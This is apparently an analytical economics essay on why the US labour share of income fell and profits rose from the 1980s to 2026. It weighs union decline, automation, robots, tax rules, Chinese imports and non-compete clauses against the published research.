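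Rising markups could also explain higher profits, but Stansbury and Summers reject them as the main cause because unemployment and inflation both fell. A firm that gains monopoly power raises its prices, sells less and needs fewer workers, so rising markups should have increased unemployment and, for a time, inflation. Consumer prices rose 13.5% in 1980 and about 2% in 1999. Unemployment was below 5% for nearly half of the period from 1997 to 2019, although economists had previously thought that such low rates would make inflation speed up.

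Weaker worker power can hold down wages, unemployment and inflation at the same time. Cheaper labour gives firms a reason to hire, and fewer unemployed people hold out for a well-paid union job when few such jobs exist. When unemployment is low, workers who cannot easily demand higher pay also put less upward pressure on prices.

Stansbury and Summers tested the link between labour rents and unemployment by comparing states from 1984 to 2016. A fall in labour rents of 1% of a state's GDP was associated with a 0.15 percentage point lower unemployment rate. At that rate, the national fall in rents between 1982 and 2016 would have lowered unemployment by about three quarters of a point. But up to 1996 rents fell by only 2.3% of gross value added, which would have lowered unemployment by about a third of a point.

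The comparison of industries is less convincing. Lower rents go with lower unemployment only after Stansbury and Summers control for both permanent differences between industries and nationwide changes from year to year. Without these controls, the relationship reverses.

### Ageing and the fall in unemployment

Unemployment fell from 5.8% in 1979 to 4.2% in 1999, and the ageing of the baby boomers explains part of that fall without any change in bargaining. The share of workers under 25 in the labour force fell from about 24% to 16%. Because their unemployment rate is typically 7 or 8 percentage points higher than that of older workers, this reduced the national rate by roughly 0.6 points. In the 1960s and 1970s, the share of young workers had risen, which raised the national rate.

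Ageing therefore explains more than a third of the fall in unemployment. But unemployment also fell within age groups, from about 12% to 10% for the under-25s and from about 4% to 3% for everyone else, which ageing does not explain. Nor can ageing account for the pattern across states, because Stansbury and Summers find the link between rents and unemployment separately among people aged 16 to 24 and 25 to 54, though not among those aged 55 to 65.

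Together, ageing and the estimated effect of lost rents account for about 1 point of the 1.6-point fall. The late-1990s boom could easily account for the rest. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1979 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2000. If workers' wage demands lag behind such an acceleration, firms can hire more people without raising prices faster. The productivity slowdown of the 1970s had the opposite effect.

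Unemployment may have fallen partly because some people stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. Lawrence Katz suggested in the discussion of the paper that less-educated workers might have done this when they could no longer find well-paid jobs. The proportion of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work did fall, from about 94% in 1979 to 92% in 1999.

### Objections to the estimate of lost rents

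Davis accepts that the average worker lost rents but doubts that workers as a whole did. The survey records very high earnings only up to a limit, and many people refuse to report their pay. In the survey's annual supplement, non-response to earnings questions rose from about 18% in 1987 to 43% in 2015. The top 1% of earners roughly doubled their share of all wages, to about 15% in 2016. If a bank cuts its clerks' pay and gives the money to its traders, the survey may record only the clerks' loss.

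Stansbury and Summers acknowledge that their figures describe most workers but leave out the highest paid. They argue that including top earners in finance would change little because there are few of them. Davis replies that a few people with enormous pay can greatly affect total rents. Davis is right about the total, so the 6-point estimate is better evidence of what ordinary workers lost than of what owners gained.

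John Haltiwanger objected that pay differences between industries have widened in the employer records he studied with James Spletzer, whereas Stansbury and Summers find that they narrowed. Stansbury answered that high earners have increasingly clustered in high-paying industries. The differences widen in the raw survey data too, but they narrow once the data are adjusted for workers' occupations and personal characteristics. Much of the narrowing also came before 1997, when Haltiwanger and Spletzer's data begin.

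Christina Patterson questioned whether workers had lost power inside their firms. Using tax data, Jae Song and colleagues found that differences in what firms pay similar workers barely changed between 1980 and 2013. Low-skilled workers, such as cleaners now employed by contractors, may instead have moved to firms with few rents to share. More bargaining power would then do little for them, because their employers have no large profits to bargain over. Stansbury and Summers count outsourcing as one way workers lost power, so the disagreement is partly about how to define a loss of power.

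Daron Acemoglu's objection, which is harder to answer, is that labour rents are an outcome that automation can reduce along with the labour share. Suppose a robot replaces a unionised welder on $35 an hour, who then finds a shop job at $20. Measured rents and the labour share both fall, but no law or union rule has changed. A strong correlation between rents and the labour share would therefore exaggerate the importance of worker power. Acemoglu suggested calculating limits for the size of this error. Summers agreed that economists need to understand the causes better, but the published paper does not contain such limits. Unions declined similarly across very different sectors, so automation is unlikely to have caused the whole loss, though it could still account for a substantial part.

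### Why wage inequality is a different question

Much of the best research on labour institutions in these decades concerns inequality among workers, which is different from the division of income between workers and owners. If a firm that paid two workers 60 and 40 pays them 70 and 30 after its union disappears, inequality rises but the labour share does not change. If it instead cuts both wages by a tenth, the labour share falls but relative pay stays the same.

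Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, used opinion polls of about 980,000 respondents, mostly from Gallup, to trace union membership back to 1936. When unions were at their largest, their members were less educated and more often nonwhite than other workers. Union households have earned about 10 to 20% more than similar nonunion households throughout, even as the membership changed. Using several methods, Farber and colleagues find that unions reduce inequality and explain a significant part of its large fall between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. The decline of unions after 1980 therefore plausibly raised inequality, but the strongest evidence comes from the earlier period.

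DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, studied the rise in wage inequality from 1979 to 1988. They reweighted survey data to estimate the distribution of wages if institutions had not changed. They found that the falling real minimum wage and the decline of unions each explained a significant part of the increase, with the minimum wage mattering most for women and unions for men. The working-paper version adds that changes in the supply of and demand for different workers, including any effect of computers on the demand for skills, were also important.

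Other estimates for men vary with the method. *The Effect of Unions on the Distribution of Wages* attributes one fifth of the rise in the variance of men's wages between 1973 and 1987 to changes in unionisation. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd also count non-union firms that once raised pay to keep unions out. Including these firms doubles the contribution of unions' decline to male wage inequality between 1979 and 2017. When they also include the minimum wage's effect on people who earn somewhat more than the minimum, the decline in the minimum wage explains two thirds of the rise in inequality in the lower part of the women's wage distribution.

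These results show that institutions changed pay on a large scale, but they cannot show how much of the lost pay went to owners and how much to better-paid colleagues.

### What computers changed

Firms bought many computers in the 1980s, but Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slow productivity growth suggests that computers were not yet taking over many tasks at a large saving, although it doesn't rule out "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation began to outpace the creation of new tasks after 1987. In Jacobo's 2023 model, automation reduces the labour share mainly in the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

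Automation is therefore a poor explanation for the recovery in profits that began in the early 1980s. Lower interest payments contributed more directly. The capital-output ratio provides inconclusive evidence for these decades. Jacobo finds that the ratio has risen since the late 1960s and that changes in labour institutions cannot explain the rise. But Stansbury and Summers show that net investment by nonfinancial corporations fell as a share of their output at current prices, and that this share did not rise even after adjustment for cheaper equipment.

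Cheaper computers may have raised the labour share. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, cheaper machines that do the same tasks as before raise the share slightly, by 1.3 points in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.8. An effect of that size could have hidden part of what workers lost as unions declined.

### Did the labour share fall too late?

Between 1980 and 2000, private-sector union density fell by 11 percentage points, but in early 2000 the official labour share was only 2.3 points below its 1960 high. Over the next two decades, density fell by 3 points while the labour share dropped steeply. If the decline of unions caused this drop, most of the effect came after 2000, when most of the decline had already happened.

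The mismatch is smaller than these numbers suggest, because union rents were never a large part of national income. Stansbury and Summers estimate that they were only 3.0% of net value added in 1982 and fell by 1.3 points by 1996. All labour rents together fell by 2.8 points over the same period, a loss that normal fluctuations in the official series could easily hide. But the small size of these rents also limits how much of the later decline lost worker power can explain. Labour rents fell by another 3.0 points from 1996 to 2016, while the official labour share has fallen by 11.1 points since 2000. Stansbury and Summers can account for the whole decline in their own series partly because that decline is smaller, being measured after depreciation and only to 2016.

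Rising pay at the top also concealed losses for other workers. The top 1% of earners received roughly 7% of all wages in 1980 and 12% in 2000. With a constant labour share of 64%, the share of income going to all other earners would have fallen from 59.5% to 56.3%. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to ordinary workers' bargaining power. Rising top pay does less to explain profits, because money that goes to highly paid employees does not go to owners. Salaried executives also accounted for only a small part of the rise in top incomes. Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim estimated that managers in the top 1% who worked for closely held businesses gained 2.2 points of national income between 1979 and 2005, compared with 0.4 points for salaried managers in the top 1%.

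The late-1990s boom may also help explain the delay. The official labour share dipped in the mid-1990s, then recovered as unemployment fell to 4.0% in 2000. Plentiful jobs give workers better alternatives to their current jobs, even if unions are weak. Employees also cashed in stock options at very high share prices, which raised measured pay. Dividing the data at 2000 therefore understates the earlier decline and exaggerates the later one. But in 2019 the labour share was still below its 2000 level despite low unemployment, so the boom can explain only part of the difference between the two periods.

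Some effects of lost worker power may have taken decades, because a firm can cut pay for new employees or move jobs to contractors while its older workers stay on better terms until they retire. The estimates of rents partly fit this pattern, since industry rents fell by 0.8 points between 1982 and 1996 and by 1.6 points in the following decade. However, Blanchard and Giavazzi's model predicts that unemployment, rather than the labour share, responds late. Imports from China and industrial robots also spread quickly after the mid-1990s, so Acemoglu's objection is strongest for the years in which industry rents fell fastest.

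## 2000 to 2019: the steep fall in the labour share

The official labour share fell by about 7 points between 2000 and 2010. It then stayed near 57% until 2019, even though unemployment dropped steeply.

Part of the drop only reversed a rise in the labour share during the dot-com boom, when employees cashed in stock options. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) found in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* that this effect was concentrated in a few industries. Makers of computers and electronics paid their employees 75% of value added in 1996 and 112% in 2000. In data processing the figure reached 181%. Technology and investment banking produced about 7% of value added in nonfarm business, but they accounted for about half of the rise and fall in employees' share between 1998 and 2003.

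The labour share kept falling after the options boom had faded. According to Elsby and colleagues, the decline after 2000 came from a sharp slowdown in hourly pay growth, not from faster growth in output per hour. Growth in capital per hour worked also slowed, which is a problem for the theory that cheaper machines lowered the labour share. Even with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, quality-adjusted capital per worker would have to more than double to lower the share by 8%. Employees' share also didn't fall more in industries whose equipment became cheaper faster, and if anything it fell slightly less.

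The slowdown in capital growth is also hard to reconcile with automation as an explanation. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, automating five of them without cutting wages requires at least 20% more capital. Automation on that scale should have sped up investment, unless firms were cutting back on other equipment at the same time.

### Which industries account for the fall

A national labour share can fall because industries pay out less of their income to workers, or because activity moves to industries that already paid out less. Elsby and colleagues separated these two effects for 1987 to 2011. They counted only employees' pay, which avoids having to divide self-employment income between labour and capital.

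| | Employees' share, 1987 | Employees' share, 2011 | Effect of the change in share, in points | Effect of the industry's growth or shrinkage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable manufacturing | 78.7% | 68.4% | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Nondurable manufacturing | 62.3% | 40.4% | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 58.2% | 53.8% | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Information | 47.8% | 42.5% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
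| Finance and property | 24.8% | 24.9% | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Professional and business services | 70.9% | 72.5% | +0.2 | +3.6 |
| Education and health | 85.0% | 86.3% | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| All nonfarm business, including smaller sectors | 57.4% | 53.7% | −3.6 | −0.1 |

In durable manufacturing, for example, employees' share fell by 10.3 points. The sector produced on average 9.7% of value added, so this fall lowered the national labour share by 1.0 point.

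Falling labour shares within manufacturing account for 2.6 points, or about two thirds, of the national decline, although manufacturing produced only 21% of value added in 1987 and 13% in 2011. The shift from factories to services had almost no effect, because health care and business services pay workers at least as large a share of their income as factories did. Before 1987 that shift lowered the national labour share by 2.7 points, but rising labour shares within industries more than offset this.

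Bunker's *Does this explain the decline in the labour share of income?* reports a similar result for 1960 to 2005. Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado, Ngo Van Long and Markus Poschke found that changes within manufacturing and services mattered more than the shift from manufacturing to services. In their explanation, technology raised workers' productivity faster in manufacturing than in services, and the elasticity of substitution was below 1 in both.

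If factory workers become 10% more productive while their hourly pay grows only at the slower national average rate, each unit of work costs the factory less. With an elasticity below 1, the factory does not use enough extra labour to offset the lower cost, so its labour share falls even though no machine has taken over anyone's task. This theory explains why the share fell further in manufacturing than in services, but not why the national decline sped up after 2000.

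Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The micro-level anatomy of the labor share decline*, found that the labour share for US manufacturing as a whole fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the typical factory's share rose by more than 3 points. Production moved to factories whose labour share fell as they grew. These factories had high revenue per worker rather than low wages, so a general squeeze on factory pay is unlikely to be the main cause.

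### What robots did to local jobs and wages

The most careful evidence on automation in these years concerns industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or package without an operator. Their number in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, adding about one robot per thousand workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studies how this affected 722 commuting zones, the areas within which most people both live and work.

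Nobody records how many robots each area has, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure to robots. They used its mix of industries in 1970 and the growth in robot use in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Adoption in Europe is a better guide to what the technology had made possible than adoption in the United States, where a carmaker might buy robots because of a dispute with its workers or a loss of orders.

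From 1990 to 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the losses were in construction, shops and personal services, because people who lose factory jobs spend less locally. The areas that later became most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Exposure to computers and other equipment had no similar negative effects.

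The national effect is smaller than the local one because a robot in Detroit also benefits people elsewhere, who can buy cheaper cars and some of whom own shares in the companies that profit. After allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced national employment by 0.2 points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42%. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it relies on a model of trade between areas and on assumed values, such as a 30% cost saving from using robots.

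Labour share figures are available for industries but not for individual commuting zones. Across 19 industries, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the labour share between 1992 and 2007. Manufacturing gained about seven robots per thousand workers, which implies a fall of 5.6 points in its labour share. Since manufacturing produced about 17% of value added over the period, robots would have lowered the national labour share by roughly 1 point.

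That estimate is useful as a rough guide, though it rests on only 19 industries. If it is right, robots were a substantial cause of the fall in manufacturing's labour share but a minor cause of the national fall. The pattern within manufacturing also suggests that there were other causes. Carmakers, electronics firms and makers of metal products, which all produce durable goods, used about 60% of all robots, but nondurable goods contributed more to the decline.

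### Automation beyond robots

Firms also automate with software, machine tools and self-service checkouts. To capture all of this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used their measure based on unexplained changes in industries' labour shares. They count a fall over five years as displacement by machines and a rise as the effect of new tasks.

By this measure, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987 and by 0.70% a year from 1987 to 2017. New tasks raised it by 0.47% a year in the earlier period and 0.35% in the later one. The gap between the two effects after 1987 adds up to about 10% over thirty years, or around 6 percentage points of the labour share. Displacement sped up most in manufacturing.

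These numbers show how large the change in tasks must have been if it caused the decline. They are weaker evidence that machines were the cause, because a factory's labour share has the same unexplained fall whether it moves its sewing to Mexico or buys sewing robots.

In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) started instead from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. They looked at productivity growth common to the same industry in different countries, because if carmakers become more productive in most rich countries at once, the cause is more likely to be technology than one country's policies. They then traced the effects of this growth on suppliers, customers and the wider economy.

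Industries with fast productivity growth employed fewer people, but Autor and Salomons found that customer industries and higher overall demand made up for the lost jobs. Nothing made up for the fall in the labour share. Grossman and Oberfield summarise the estimated effects for 19 countries from 1970 to 2007:

| Channel | Change in the labour share, as a percentage of its level |
|---|---|
| Within the industry that became more productive | −5.2% |
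| Through suppliers and customers | −2.6% |
| Through changes in what consumers buy | −0.7% |
| Through the changing sizes of industries | −1.7% |
| Total | about −10% |

A fall of 10% from a share of 67% is about 7 percentage points. The effect was absent in the 1970s and grew stronger later, which Autor and Salomons argue was mainly because wages responded less to productivity. But total factor productivity also rises when managers organise work better or engineers improve a product, so automation does not account for all of the effect. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that their results do not explain why the labour share fell faster in the 2000s.

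### Why effects on industries may not add up

Comparisons between industries or areas leave out anything that affects all of them equally, most importantly the general level of wages. Grossman and Oberfield argue that such comparisons can therefore show a fall in the labour share even when the national share has not fallen.

Suppose an industry has a labour share of 65% and an elasticity of substitution of 0.65. If its workers become 10% more productive and their hourly pay stays the same, its labour share falls to 64.2%. A researcher who compares this industry with others will correctly find that productivity growth lowered its labour share. But if workers in every industry become 10% more productive, firms compete for them and wages rise. Once the capital stock has adjusted, wages are also 10% higher, and the labour share is back at 65% everywhere.

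This objection applies directly to Autor and Salomons, who estimate a coefficient of −0.58. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that technology of this kind, which makes workers more productive without replacing them, would produce a coefficient of −0.54 in such a comparison even if the national labour share never changed. However, the −0.54 is the effect on the ratio of labour's share to capital's share. The effect on the labour share itself would be only about −0.19, a third of Autor and Salomons's estimate. The objection therefore weakens the figure of 7 points considerably, but does not rule out that some technology favoured capital.

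The same difficulty arises in extending the results of the robot studies from industries to the nation. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, whose work Grossman and Oberfield also review, found that the labour share fell in German areas with more robots relative to other areas, but total employment did not fall. If cheaper German cars raised real wages throughout the country, a comparison between areas would not capture that gain.

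### Why automate when labour was cheap?

Under Zeira's cost rule, expensive labour could have encouraged automation in the 1960s. In the 2000s, though, hourly pay was growing slowly and unions were weak, so better or cheaper machines must have encouraged it instead, and taxes may have helped.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the government taxes workers much more heavily than machines. They estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5% on labour, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

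Much of the difference comes from the rules on depreciation. A firm can deduct wages from its taxable income at once, but it normally has to deduct the price of a machine over several years. In 2002 Congress let firms deduct 30% of the price of new equipment immediately, and in 2003 it raised this to 50%. The provision lapsed after 2004 and returned in 2008. The immediate deduction rose to 100% for a time in 2010–11 and again from late 2017.

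The sanding machine from the earlier example costs $30,000 a year. Suppose the corporate tax rate is 35%, and the firm discounts future tax savings at 8% a year. If the firm has to spread the deduction over five years, the machine pays off only when it replaces a worker who costs at least $33,300 a year. If the firm can deduct the whole price at once, the threshold drops to $30,000. The immediate deduction therefore gives the firm a reason to replace a worker who costs $31,000 a year.

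The timing fits the 2000s reasonably well, but the effect on the labour share is probably small. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that replacing the taxes of the 2010s with the best possible ones would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by only 0.8 percentage points. Direct evidence on the depreciation rules supports this explanation even less. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Mark Curtis and colleagues found that the American factories that benefited most from faster deductions bought more equipment but also hired more workers, because cheaper capital let them expand.

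### Offshoring and Chinese imports

Trade with China changed more abruptly than robot use or tax policy. Congress gave China permanent normal trading status in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. US imports of Chinese goods rose from about $100 billion in 2000 to more than $320 billion in 2007. American manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, though the 2008–09 recession caused some of the loss.

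Imports can lower the labour share if they replace the most labour-intensive part of production. The furniture maker from the first section has value added of 1,000 and pays 600 in wages. Suppose 160 of those wages go to people who sew cushions, and the firm starts buying the same cushions abroad for 150 instead. Its value added falls to 850 and its wages to 440, so its labour share drops from 60% to 52%, even though the remaining workers earn the same as before.

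Elsby and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to imports by how much more the industry would have to produce if the United States made everything it imports. Across 59 industries, a 1-point increase in exposure between 1993 and 2010 was associated with a fall of 0.87 points in employees' share of value added. Added up over all industries, this relationship could account for 3.3 points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share. Reshef and Santoni also find that trade in intermediate inputs lowers labour shares.

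The 3.3-point figure is too large to take literally. Elsby and colleagues say the result is not causal, and import growth explains only 22% of the differences between industries. Industries that were already declining for other reasons may have attracted more imports. The measure also includes imports from all countries, so it cannot show whether labour-intensive work moved to places with low wages. A later study by Autor and colleagues, cited by Grossman and Oberfield, found that the labour share fell no more in manufacturing industries where Chinese imports grew faster.

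China's growth may also have affected American factories by raising the world price of metals and other raw materials in the early 2000s. Juanma Castro Vincenzi and Benny Kleinman found that the labour share fell most in industries that rely heavily on bought-in materials. An industry with an average rise in the price of its imported materials had a labour share 6.2 points lower than one with no rise. This explanation would fit the date of the break, but their study too compares industries, so its estimate may not describe the national effect.

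The evidence that imports did harm is stronger for employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports lowered the share of the population in work by about 1 percentage point in the affected areas, two and a half times as much as robots did.

### Why trade and automation are hard to separate

Robots are the easiest form of automation to distinguish from trade. They spread fastest in carmaking, plastics, chemicals and metal products, while textiles and furniture, where Chinese competition was severe, adopted few. Chinese imports grew somewhat more slowly in manufacturing industries with more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo are therefore unlikely to have mistaken the effect of Chinese competition for that of robots.

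The broader measures of automation cannot separate its effect from that of trade. Better computers help a firm both run a factory with fewer people and coordinate suppliers in Shenzhen. A firm that loses customers to imports may automate to survive. If it closes its labour-intensive factory and keeps an automated one, its average labour share falls even though it has bought no new machines. Abdih and Danninger, at the International Monetary Fund, attribute more of the decline to the automation of routine tasks than to trade, but the two causes are too closely connected for such a ranking to be reliable.

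Unlike automation, offshoring a labour-intensive step requires no new machines in the United States, so the slowdown in capital growth after 2000 slightly favours offshoring over automation as an explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because offshoring also raises the capital-output ratio by leaving the capital-intensive steps at home.

### What labour institutions can explain

Private-sector unions were already small by 2000, but employers gained power in other ways. Right-to-work laws, which ban contracts that require every worker a union represents to pay it fees, took effect in Oklahoma in 2001 and in Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin, West Virginia and Kentucky between 2012 and 2017. More firms also contracted out cleaning, security and other work.

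Non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, applied to many workers besides executives. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found in a 2014 survey that about 18% of American workers had one. The clauses worsen workers' outside options, because the best alternative job is often with a competitor. After Oregon banned them for most low-paid workers in 2008, Michael Lipsitz and Starr found that hourly workers' pay rose by 2 to 3%. If a national ban raised everyone's pay by that much without changing output, it would raise a labour share of 57% by between 1 and 2 points. But there is no comparable survey from 2000, so nobody knows how much of this effect arose after that year.

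Weak worker power explains the 2010s better than automation does. When unemployment fell below 4%, workers should have been able to demand a larger share of income, as they did in the late 1960s and late 1990s. Yet the labour share barely moved, and inflation stayed low. The rise in pre-tax profits, from between 7% and 8% of GDP in 2000 to 11.5% in 2019, also fits this explanation, although lower interest payments account for part of the increase.

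Over a longer period, profits give weaker evidence of a transfer from workers to owners. Elsby and colleagues found that employees' share of nonfarm business income was 3.9 points lower in 2010–12 than its average for 1948–87. The share going to profits had risen by only 0.5 points, while the share going to rent, interest and depreciation had risen by 3.9. Depreciation should rise if firms use more equipment and software that wears out quickly. A simple transfer from workers to owners would have raised profits by much more.

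These changes, like the earlier decline of unions, do not easily explain the sudden fall after 2000. Five of the six new right-to-work laws came after the labour share had dropped. Grossman and Oberfield note that most studies find falling concentration in local labour markets, so local employers do not seem to have become fewer. Subcontracting and non-compete clauses probably spread gradually, which would produce a slow decline.

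Elsby and colleagues also looked for a direct link with unions. Employees' share fell somewhat more in industries where union coverage fell more, enough to account for 1.5 points of the national decline, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The link disappeared once they controlled for imports. Unions may still have mattered, because imports may have lowered pay partly by destroying unionised jobs. A union that could once have made it expensive for a company to close a factory had much less power to do so by 2001. Earlier losses of worker power could therefore have increased the effect of Chinese competition on wages, even if they did not determine its timing.

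## 2020 to 2026: record profits and a record low labour share

After about a decade near 57%, the official labour share fell again, to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) takes that figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release of 5 November and calls it the lowest since 1947. The second-quarter figure, first published as 52.8%, has since been revised to about 53.4%, judging by the 0.7% fall in the Bureau's index. Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, a cruder measure, was 49.6% in the third quarter.

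The official labour share fell in two steps, settling at about 54.5% by 2024 and then starting to fall again in mid-2025. Unemployment was low for most of this time. After spiking in 2020, it dropped to 3.4% in early 2023, rose to 4.4% by December 2025 and was back at about 4.0% in November 2026.

### Prices, pay and productivity

Productivity growth did not speed up when the second step began, but prices did.

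| Change | 2024 | 2025 | Year to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | 5.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Price of output | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, after consumer prices | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Labour share, relative to its level | +0.4% | −0.2% | −1.6% |

The first two columns come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release and cover all business. The last column covers nonfarm business and includes the November revisions. Its figures for pay and output prices are derived from the published changes in unit labour costs (pay per unit of output), productivity and the labour share.

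If output prices had risen by 2.4% again in the latest year, the same growth in pay and productivity would have left the labour share unchanged. The share fell because pay did not keep up with the prices firms charged. This doesn't prove that inflation caused the fall, since pay might also have grown more slowly if prices had. In the second quarter of 2026, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations grew at an annual rate of 43%. They had last grown that fast in 2021, during the previous burst of inflation.

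Oil caused much of the 2026 price surge. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated in August that consumer prices had risen at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter, or 3.6% excluding food and energy. Cost-of-living clauses, which shifted part of the cost of the 1970s oil shock to employers, now cover few workers. The United States also exports more oil and gas than it imports, so higher energy prices add to the profits of American producers. Part of the fall in the labour share in 2026 may therefore be unrelated to technology or bargaining.

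Pay in the typical job probably lost a little purchasing power over the past year, even though average hourly compensation in the productivity statistics rose 1.0% after inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows private-sector wages and salaries down 0.6% after inflation in the year to September. The index is a better guide to the typical job because it follows a fixed mix of jobs and leaves out stock options. Average compensation also rises when executives cash in their options or when firms hire fewer beginners.

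### How high profits are

Published figures for the profit share in 2026 range from 12% to 15% of GDP, mainly because definitions of profit differ. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives only dollar changes in profits. Profits before tax, after depreciation and interest, rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates. Together, these increases equal about 1.8% of GDP.

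EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that profits grew 23% in the year to the third quarter, while GDP grew 6%. The 13.37% probably refers to domestic profits before tax, because International Business Times reports that these grew 23.4%. Adding the official changes to the 12.1% that Greg Ip calculated for the first quarter gives a similar figure, about 13.5%.

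Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco put profits at 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. That figure probably includes what American companies earn abroad. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that profits after corporate income tax were 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000.

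If the 13.37% figure is right, the profit share rose by almost 1.9 points in a year. The labour share of nonfarm business fell by about 0.9 points, equivalent to 0.7% of GDP. More than half of the rise in the profit share must then have come from falls in the shares of other incomes, such as interest, taxes on production or the earnings of the self-employed.

### Scarce workers and rising low wages

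The years 2020 to 2022 were the best test of worker power in decades. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for four months. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than their old pay. A supplement of $300 a week followed in 2021. When the economy reopened, employers competed for scarce applicants. By March 2022 there were about 12 million job openings, roughly two for every unemployed person.

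David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay at the bottom rose much faster than pay at the top, reversing about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. Young workers without a college degree gained most, and low wages grew faster in states where labour was scarcer. These workers had also become more likely to leave badly paid jobs for better ones, which in the bargaining model means that their outside options had improved.

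Scarce labour probably did more to raise low wages than unemployment benefits did. About half of the states ended the federal supplements in June or July 2021, before the supplements expired nationally in September. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared people who had been receiving benefits in those states with recipients elsewhere. Early withdrawal reduced the share on benefits by 35 percentage points but raised the share in work by only 4.4 points. Low wages also kept growing quickly in 2022, after the supplements had ended everywhere.

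These gains were too small to raise the national labour share much. If the lowest-paid third of workers receive 12% of all pay, a 6% rise in their wages alone raises total pay by 0.7%, which would lift a labour share of 57% to 57.4%. Prices also rose faster than the average worker's pay in 2021 and 2022. The episode is therefore good evidence that better outside options raise low wages, but it provides little evidence on whether they can raise labour's share of income when firms are free to raise prices.

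### Weak hiring, unions and strikes

Workers' outside options have worsened since 2022, although the unemployment rate hardly shows it. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, according to Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*. In September 2026 there were 7.5 million job openings and 3.4 million quits, down from a peak of 4.5 million quits a month. Unemployment stayed low because firms laid off few people, but for someone thinking of asking for a raise, the chance of finding another job matters more than the risk of a layoff.

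This fits the slow growth of real pay, but the timing is imperfect. Job openings had already dropped to about 7.5 million by the end of 2024, yet the labour share was steady that year. Hiring weakened later. In *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a labour market that had slowed through the summer of 2025 and was stabilising by February 2026. The expiry of benefits in 2021 is an even less likely cause of a fall that began four years later.

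Unions became more active, but union density slipped from 10.3% of employees in 2019 to 9.9% in 2024. The 33 large strikes and lockouts in 2023 were the most since 2000, but far fewer than the 235 in 1979. After a six-week strike in 2023, the United Auto Workers won a 25% raise over four and a half years and regained the cost-of-living clauses it had given up after the financial crisis.

In the year to September 2026, wages in private industry rose 4.3% for union members and 3.0% for other workers. After inflation, members gained about 0.6% and other workers lost about 0.7%. Some of the difference is catch-up, because union contracts last for years and members' pay had lagged in 2021 and 2022. Union members are only about 6% of private employees, so an extra 1.3% for them adds less than 0.1% to total pay. Unions may still protect their members from inflation, but they have too few members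 to keep the national labour share from falling.

### Has AI moved the national shares?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI of this kind can't explain the fall in the labour share before then, or why capital became more profitable at the start of the decade. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who finds that the rate of return on capital in nonfinancial corporations rose around the pandemic and has stayed at the higher level.

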